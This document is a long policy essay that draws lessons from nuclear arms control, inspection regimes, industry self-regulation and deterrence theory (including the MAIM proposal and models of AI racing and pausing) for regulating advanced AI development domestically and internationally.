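Nuclear arms control started from the idea that two enemies can both gain by limiting their weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), when the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms race, and limiting the violence if war comes (as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019)). Regulators and developers also have conflicting aims and a common interest in avoiding disaster.

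Schelling and Halperin were most worried about weapons that give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. A peaceful state that expects an attack may strike first because waiting looks worse. An agreement that made each side's weapons harder to destroy in a surprise attack would reduce this danger, even if neither side gave up any missiles. Schelling wrote in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) that it wasn't clear arms control would always reduce the level of armament. Similarly, an AI agreement could be useful if it gave developers less reason to rush, even if their models kept improving.

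The parties to an arms control agreement don't need the same motives. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: to disarm, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage over the other side. He argues that the Nixon administration combined all three when it negotiated limits on missile defenses in 1972.

### The security dilemma

Jervis describes a security dilemma in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten Germany's trade and colonies. An AI developer that speeds up only to avoid being overtaken puts similar pressure on its rivals.

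The dilemma is milder when defense is easier than attack, when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when a state can survive being cheated. In the debate over whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. People who disagree about how fast to develop AI often disagree about whether they could survive a rival's temporary lead.

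Jervis argues that cooperation is most likely to succeed when a state would lose little if the other side cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed. Inspections help by giving early warning, though even perfect inspections can't guarantee that a peaceful state won't become aggressive later. Splitting a large bargain into small steps also helps, because neither side can lose much at any one step.

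All this advice suits rivals who mainly want to be safe. Jervis contrasts it, in a later essay called *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, with deterrence theory, which holds that wars start when states fail to threaten aggressors convincingly. Reassurance can calm a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, as it did when Britain tried to conciliate Hitler. A regulator has a similar problem, since assurance may restrain a developer that fears its rivals but not one that simply finds cheating profitable.

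### How much inspection a deal can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states make so few arms control agreements because inspections that could expose cheating may also reveal military weaknesses. For example, a visit to check that a military base has no forbidden weapons may also reveal how to attack the base.

In their model, one state can try to build a new weapon in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ, and the deal collapses into war or an arms race. A deal can deter cheating if

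δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

where δ is the value of the next period relative to this one, S is what the two states together save by having a deal, W is what the armed state could expect to get, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is the largest expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying to build it.

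Suppose the two states are in a dispute over something worth 10. In a conflict, the watching state gets 5, the other state gets 3, and 2 is wasted. With the new weapon, the other state could get 8. An attempt to get the weapon costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, and δ is 0.9. A deal then needs at least a 31% chance of detecting each failed attempt. If spies and satellites can provide this, the states don't need inspectors. If spies and satellites provide only 10%, inspectors have to supply the rest.

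The table shows what happens if each 10-percentage-point increase in detection also exposes military secrets, which would shift some value from the inspected state to the inspecting state in a conflict.

| Value shifted per 10 points of detection | Minimum detection needed to deter cheating | Maximum detection that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 47% |
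| 0.4 | 51% | 38%, so no deal is possible |

The minimum level of inspection rises because leaked information leaves the inspected state weaker if the deal collapses, which makes the new weapon more attractive. Above the maximum level, no division of the benefits can both keep the inspecting state from exploiting what it has learned and keep the inspected state from shutting the inspectors out. Proposing tougher inspections can therefore destroy an agreement that weaker ones would have supported.

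The minimum chance of detection also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. If the weapon raised the state's share to 9 instead of 8, a deal would need a 43% chance of detection even with no leaks. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

Inspections can fail when they also threaten a government's security, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programs. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing these inspections. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that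 Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Battleships were easier to limit in the 1920s than nuclear weapons were later. They took years to build, usually in the open, so the great powers could limit them without inspectors. The powers made no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because factories and workers could quickly switch from civilian to military use. Inspectors could have checked for such a switch, but Britain feared they would reveal how small its military stocks were.

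### Four attempts to control weapons

These conditions help explain why four major attempts at arms control had such different results.

| | What it covered | How parties could check | What a violation could gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All nuclear weapons and dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would control the work and inspect | Possibly the world's only nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union rejected it |
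| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) | Long-range missile launchers and missile defenses | Satellites and other national intelligence | Some extra launchers or a head start on defenses | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, shared data and on-site inspections | Mobile missiles that could strike with little warning | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
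| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspectors | A weapon that other countries had given up | It remains in force, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it |

The United States proposed the Baruch Plan while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It offered to give them up once international controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. Either order would have left one side exposed. The plan also required intrusive inspections in the Soviet Union, one of the world's most secretive countries. The Soviets were already working on their own bomb, which they tested in 1949.

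SALT I needed far less trust. The superpowers had failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, which could count missile silos. But SALT I didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. A limit on computing power would give AI developers a similar reason to look for more efficient training methods.

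Checking compliance can't preserve an agreement once a party no longer wants what it provides. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The treaty survived after the United States discovered a forbidden Soviet radar in 1983, which the Soviet Union admitted was a violation in 1989. But the United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because it wanted defenses against smaller states.

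The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which could be hidden from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories either. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a radiation detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could use it to check for a violation without learning the missile's design.

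Technology only partly explains the INF Treaty's success. Soviet leaders decided that their military had resisted inspections more to hide its incompetence than to protect the country. In his later essay, Jervis credits the Soviet Union's internal reforms more than technical ingenuity for the period's progress. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval more generally can open the way to agreements. Better instruments may therefore make a deal possible years before leaders are willing to sign it.

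INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew five years later, also objecting that the treaty didn't bind China. Wider conflict also damaged New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired in February 2026.

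*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency to inspect countries or enforce its rules. Biological weapons are easy to hide because much of the equipment also makes vaccines and medicines. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States objected that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and might expose its biological defenses and companies' trade secrets. AI companies raise a similar objection to outside evaluators.

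Informal restraint can work for a while. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defense research organization CNA, describes the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 as partly successful before it failed. The nuclear powers stopped testing without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. OpenAI could likewise end its voluntary pauses of 2026 whenever it chose.

Even good inspections achieve little if nobody acts on what they find. After the First World War, Allied inspectors could tell whether Germany was obeying the limits on its army. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published the article, argues that Washington has often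 been reluctant to confront violators because it wanted to protect the arms control process. A regulator that has publicly championed a safety scheme may be just as reluctant to admit that a developer is violating it.

### The power companies that inspected each other

Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI regulation than nuclear weapons are. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power companies realized that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

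INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The reports are confidential. This makes plant staff more willing to discuss their mistakes, but it also means the public can't judge how strict INPO is.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner did too little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its management, and senior executives left. The NRC's power to close a plant gave companies a reason to take INPO's private warnings seriously.

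AI developers also share a reputation, and the break-ins of summer 2026 brought scrutiny to the whole industry. But they compete much more directly than the power companies of the 1980s, most of which had regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing customers. If an AI developer loses 30 from stricter rules after a rival's accident but gains 40 in new business, it comes out 10 ahead and has little selfish reason to help prevent the accident. If it loses 60 instead, it would want to inspect its rival.

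INPO's inspectors also knew much more about running a reactor safely than anyone yet knows about controlling advanced AI. An AI version of INPO could start with better-understood problems, such as containing models during tests and keeping complete logs. It would also need a regulator with the power to stop a developer, which neither the White House Accord nor the state laws provide.

### What carries over to AI

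In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker focuses on AI systems whose training requires thousands of specialized chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with limits on these systems could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need ways to inspect the chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up a basic inspection system early, with the legal authority to expand it quickly when political support appeared.

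Klyman and Piliero agree that nuclear weapons and AI share an important similarity in their need for scarce physical inputs, with bomb-makers needing enriched uranium or plutonium and AI developers needing advanced chips. But they think the differences matter more. A nuclear power plant can run without the steps needed to make a bomb, while the same AI model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. Private companies also lead AI development. They built 51 of the notable models released in 2023, while governments built two. Once a developer publishes a model openly, nobody can recall every copy.

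Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely embedded, they are more likely to see unrelated secrets. AI presents both problems. An evaluator who needs to know how a developer trained a model may have to examine the methods that give the company its commercial lead.

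Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison altogether. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit, because one model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day. According to a note in their article, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and they edited it. They want the United States to deny its adversaries advanced chips instead.

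Their argument is strongest against a treaty that tries to limit every harmful use of AI. It is weaker against limits on large-scale training, because their proposal also depends on knowing where advanced chips go. They describe alleged smuggling and Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services, which shows that tracking chips is difficult. These gaps in tracking would weaken both export controls and a treaty, so closing them would help both.

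Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat on any treaty while American law makes American companies obey it. Even if they are right, their objection doesn't apply to domestic regulation, which would bind every developer in the country.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the upper limit on transparency is less of an obstacle for a regulator than for a treaty partner, because a regulator has legal authority and doesn't need the other side's consent. The limit still matters, because a developer that expects inspectors to leak its methods, or officials to use its records for political purposes, will hide more and lobby harder for weaker inspections. Inspections limited to a narrow question, as with the INF detector, would reduce this resistance. Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor that reports only whether a party is complying, but both sides must trust the monitor to keep everything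 else secret, as the infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows.

AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against agreed standards, while no method for examining the inside of an AI model yet produces evidence that all experts would accept. Counting chips or checking whether a developer ran a required test is therefore a more realistic starting point than certifying that a model is harmless. But even an accurate chip count would become a weaker measure of capability as training became more efficient.

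Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting conduct instead. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships operating close together, such as giving notice of dangerous maneuvers. It didn't limit the ships themselves, so it could stay useful as the technology changed. Similar rules could require AI developers to report dangerous incidents or give notice before large training runs. Such rules are easier to keep up to date than a cap on capability, but obeying them wouldn't make a model safe.

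Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years, a year longer than the takeoff in Gan's racing scenario. If AI advanced that fast, negotiators who waited for clear evidence of danger before starting on a treaty would probably finish too late. Baker advises building an incomplete inspection system early to avoid this, though governments would have to pay for it before they knew how much they would need it.

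## Can threats take the place of inspection?

States that can't agree on inspections in time may still be able to restrain each other with threats. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for years before they signed SALT I. Each expected that if it launched a nuclear attack, the other would destroy it in return, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD).

MAD depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both superpowers put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. Radar and satellites would show that an attack was coming and who had launched it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and that both sides understood what would follow.

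Suppose peace is worth 0 to each of two states. A state that strikes first gains 10 if it disarms its rival and loses 100 if the rival retaliates. A state that waits and suffers a first strike loses 100 whether or not it retaliates.

| Chance that the victim retaliates | Expected payoff from striking first | Striking first beats waiting if the chance of a rival's attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −89 | 89% |
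| 50% | −45 | 45% |
| 20% | −12 | 12% |
| 5% | +4.5 | 0%, so it always does |

A strike on a peaceful rival benefits the attacker only if the chance of retaliation is below 10/110, or about 9%. That chance depends on whether the victim still has weapons and is willing to use them. A country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by retaliating, so its threat has the same weakness as the chain store's. But even a modest chance of retaliation will deter an attacker with this much to lose.

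The last column quantifies Schelling and Halperin's worry that fear alone could start a war. If the chance of retaliation is 20%, two states that trust each other both wait. But a state that thinks it has more than a 12% chance of being attacked does better to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to be afraid. If the chance of retaliation is 90%, a state can wait even when it is fairly sure an attack is coming.

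That margin mattered because warnings were sometimes false. In 1979 a training program made American computers show a large Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on the same day another was shot down over Cuba. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weaker evidence for MAD than it looks. If each year of the Cold War had carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for four decades would still have been 67%.

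### Deterring a project by threatening to wreck it

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed an equivalent for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
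2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use those weapons. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI.
3. They could do something about it, because frontier AI needs huge data centers that spies can find and that hackers or missiles can disable.
4. They would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. A state that expected this would hold back.

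*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence mainly against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Rivals would respond in stages, known as an escalation ladder. They might start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers, backed by the threat of a wider war.

MAD threatens to punish an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM therefore doesn't need a second-strike capability. The saboteur can even stay anonymous, since a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who carries it out.

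Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation could arise by itself but would need maintenance to stay stable. Rivals would have to watch each other's projects, keep the means to disrupt them, and discuss which activities they wouldn't tolerate. They would also build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that only missiles could disable them.

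The last condition reverses the logic of second-strike capability, in which a nuclear state makes a first strike less tempting by protecting its weapons. Under MAIM, a state has to leave its AI project exposed. The ABM Treaty similarly kept states vulnerable by limiting missile defenses, and the United States eventually withdrew to build them. Each state under MAIM would likewise gain by quietly protecting its own project while its rival's stayed vulnerable.

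### Can a rival recognize the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. They can count chips and data centers, but a large purchase of advanced chips might equally be for a national cloud service. A better algorithm may matter just as much as hardware and is harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than they expected.

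Even good intelligence agencies could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that agencies would spot a real bid 90% of the time but mistake ordinary work for one 10% of the time. When they raised the alarm, the chance of a real bid would be only 32%. A state that attacked on every alarm would hit an ordinary project about two times out of three, while one that waited for better evidence might act too late.

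How late depends on how fast AI improves once it automates its own research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organization, thinks AI might then become decisive within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. They also want states to adopt inspections and other transparency measures, backed by the threat of sabotage.

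MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that using threats to gain access to a project is circular. A state that can't see the project doesn't know when to carry out its threat, so it can't easily use that threat to get access. It could threaten something it can see, such as other data centers or even targets unrelated to AI, but that would be much more like ordinary blackmail. Spying could give the state its first information about the project, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but it may also reveal how to copy it. A state that catches foreign spies in its laboratories can't easily tell whether they came to check its progress or steal its methods.

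Threats therefore can't take the place of inspection here. They can give a state a reason to accept inspectors, but without reliable information, the state making them is likely to target the wrong project or act too late.

### Where is the line?

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. A rival should judge the total danger rather than the latest step, but it would still have to explain to its allies and public why that step justified sabotage when the one before it hadn't.

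Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to find out how destructive an attack would have to be. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. If talks fail to clarify a limit, a state can use a small act of sabotage to show that a rival has crossed it.

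The comparison with law is limited because a company that disagrees with a regulator about what is reasonable can go to court, while two rival states have no court that both must obey. One state may use a small act of sabotage to communicate a limit, but the other could read it as the start of a larger attack.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But such a limit would also delay useful AI, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop only the most destabilizing projects.

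### Would sabotage work?

States have sabotaged dangerous weapons projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear program and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Germany was also already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the states that attacked them, so these cases provide little evidence of what the United States and China would dare to do to each other.

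Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the current one. They can also rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

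The threat of a delay might not deter a state that expects a very large prize. Suppose a project costs 5 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it, the state still expects to gain 10 − 5 = 5. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time for the state to expect a loss. Researchers at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state that obeys the threat loses its project anyway, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage.

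Attacks on other targets would make a state lose more by going ahead with the project. If going ahead brought a guaranteed further loss of 50, sabotage would only have to succeed more than 45% of the time. But the attacker would then be punishing the state as well as stopping the project, and MIRI considers punishment more likely to get out of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja think threats would be useful even against a state that didn't give up its project. The state would have to spend money and time protecting the project, leaving less for research. It might also switch to safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. Hendrycks and Khoja believe data centers would be hard to protect in the near term because the buildings are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that a saboteur could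 claim to have hidden malicious code in a model. Its owner might then be afraid to use the model for military work, even if the claim was false.

This advantage could disappear as security improves or training spreads across more sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Keeping projects easy to sabotage avoids that problem, but weak security also makes it easier to steal a dangerous model.

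### Would attacks lead to war?

The threat of sabotage also has to be credible, and the state that owns the project can make it less so by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the United States' 2018 nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might then choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another state came to dominate it and 200 in a nuclear war. If it thinks a project has a 50% chance of leading to its domination, and sabotage has a 40% chance of preventing this, an attack saves it 20 on average. The attack is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of nuclear war by less than 10 percentage points. If the rival were 90% sure of the danger and sabotage worked 80% of the time, it could accept an increase of up to 36 points. Poor information and unreliable sabotage therefore make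 the threat of sabotage less credible and less effective. Evidence should improve as a project nears success, but by then sabotage has less time to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States would fear a rival's superintelligence and consider attacking it even if no one had written about deterrence. Agreed limits and small first steps would at least make those attacks less sudden. They also think that pursuing total dominance could count as an act of war, and that governments that understood this would see sabotage differently. That is plausible, but this view could also make leaders more willing to attack on weak evidence.

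Delaney roughly estimates the odds that a threat would work, assuming that the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give the threat about a 25% chance of working. The estimates are personal judgments, but they show that each step can look likely even when the threat is unlikely to work overall.

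### Racing when both sides expect disaster

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that even the risk of extinction wouldn't deter states from racing. A state that stays out of the race still faces the shared danger, as a firm does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, and states fear defeat more than that danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) provides the formal model behind this argument.

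Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, and deploying it costs 10. It has a 50% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000. The table shows one state's expected payoffs. In the first row, as in Tan's model, a state that loses a safe race only misses the prize. In the second row, losing is as bad as the catastrophe.

| | Nobody deploys | The state deploys first | Its rival deploys first |
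|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat only forfeits the prize | 0 | −460 | −500 |
| Defeat is as bad as catastrophe | 0 | −460 | −1,000 |

In the first row, a state that expects its rival to deploy does 40 better by going first. Raising the loss from catastrophe to 10,000 makes both outcomes much worse but leaves the difference at 40, because the state faces the same risk either way. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20 to 1,020, and the larger catastrophe raises its upper end to 10,020. Tan compares this with nuclear war, in which a state that holds back survives and gets 0, so greater destruction does deter a first strike.

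A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's AI has only a 40% chance of being safe, the perceived advantage of going first rises from 40 to 140. This added advantage does grow with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about a disaster could be the most eager to go first.

All this assumes the rival will deploy anyway. If each state believed the other would wait, both would wait and get a payoff of 0, as in the stag hunt. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the model of Roussel and colleagues, also argues that racing is not always the best choice.

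The ability to sabotage a rival also changes Tan's result. A state does better to wait if its chance of stopping its rival's deployment is more than 8% in the first row, or more than 54% in the second. These figures leave out the risk that the attack starts a war, but they show that MAIM works best on states that fear a catastrophe more than losing.

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to make losing the AI race less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A state that expected to survive its rival's lead would have less reason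 to race or to attack.

### Threats between a regulator and a company

Sabotage between states is a poor model for regulation. A regulator can order a developer to stop and ask a court to enforce the order. Both sides expect their relationship to continue after a fine or suspension. The company can appeal, fix the problem and resume work, and it can't retaliate with military force. A mistaken suspension can still seriously harm the company, but it is easier to reverse than a missile strike.

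A regulator can also impose conditions that rival states would struggle to accept from each other. For example, it could require every developer to keep its training runs easy to halt and let inspectors test whether the halt works. No developer would then gain an advantage by making its runs harder to stop. As with threats of sabotage, the threat of a penalty has to be credible and the company has to know what would trigger it, which favors small penalties for clear violations.

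Tan proposes a legal penalty under which a developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. If the developers in the first row of the table were certain to lose a deposit of more than 40 for deploying without a certificate, neither would gain by going first. A larger prize would require a larger deposit. Tan calculates that delaying deployment until it benefited both players could require a deposit of twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, and concedes that nobody could pay that much if the catastrophe were global.

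## Can a domestic balance survive a foreign rival?

Anyone who proposes to slow AI developers at home has to answer the objection that developers abroad will carry on. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that democracies would publicly obey an international limit, while authoritarian states with secret research programs could treat it as optional. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Although he objects to rules that delay developers, he wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them to a government body in confidence.

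The larger the United States' lead over China, the more time it could lose without falling behind, but estimates of that lead are mostly judgments. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The gap in chips may be wider than the gap in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

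It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Some of the Americans who warned most loudly about a race also sold AI to the military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Alexandr Wang's company Scale AI received a $249 million defense deal in 2022. Such deals are a reason to look for independent evidence, though they don't make the warnings wrong.

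### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project puts the leader's advantage at four to eight months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes six months and models what happens if the leader pauses. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning is fast while the leader is far ahead and slows as there is less left to copy. In the simplest version, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

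T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months, where G is the initial gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning.

If the follower starts six months behind and catches up in 12 months, about 80% of its initial speed must come from learning. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, because by then it depends mostly on its own research. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months. The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it to infer the share from learning, which nobody has measured directly.

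A country can extend its lead by guarding its discoveries. In Gan's full model, halving the follower's rate of learning lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.3.

A leader can also slow down without stopping, but to stay ahead until it finishes the takeoff period, it has to spend at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research. The common rule in Gan's model of three competing developers sets that share at 0.06%. A foreign follower would overtake the three developers after about 13.6 months, so the industry could lose its lead by keeping to the pace that would suit it without a foreign rival.

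### Limits that raise the global risk

Some limits make the world less safe if the rival keeps racing. The table gives Gan's estimates of the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The middle column covers the case where the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, for example because that country can then protect everyone from the other's AI. The last column covers the case where the danger continues until both have finished.

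| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Gives safety 25% without slowing down | 57% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
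| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Without a rival, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. But both rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, which gives the follower time to catch up when models are most dangerous, so two very dangerous projects then run at once. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly and does much better.

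The last column shows how much the risk depends on the follower's safety work. By default, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If it also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with a 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 47%. A leader that wants to slow down therefore has a reason to share its safety research with the rival, even while it keeps its other discoveries secret.

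### What each side would pay for an agreement

If both countries pause, neither gives up its position. Gan models the choice between pausing and advancing at a single review date. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the world that advanced AI creates at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way. Each pair lists the leader's payoff first.

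| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.6, 3.2) |
| Leader advances | (3.2, 0.6) | (1.0, 1.0) |

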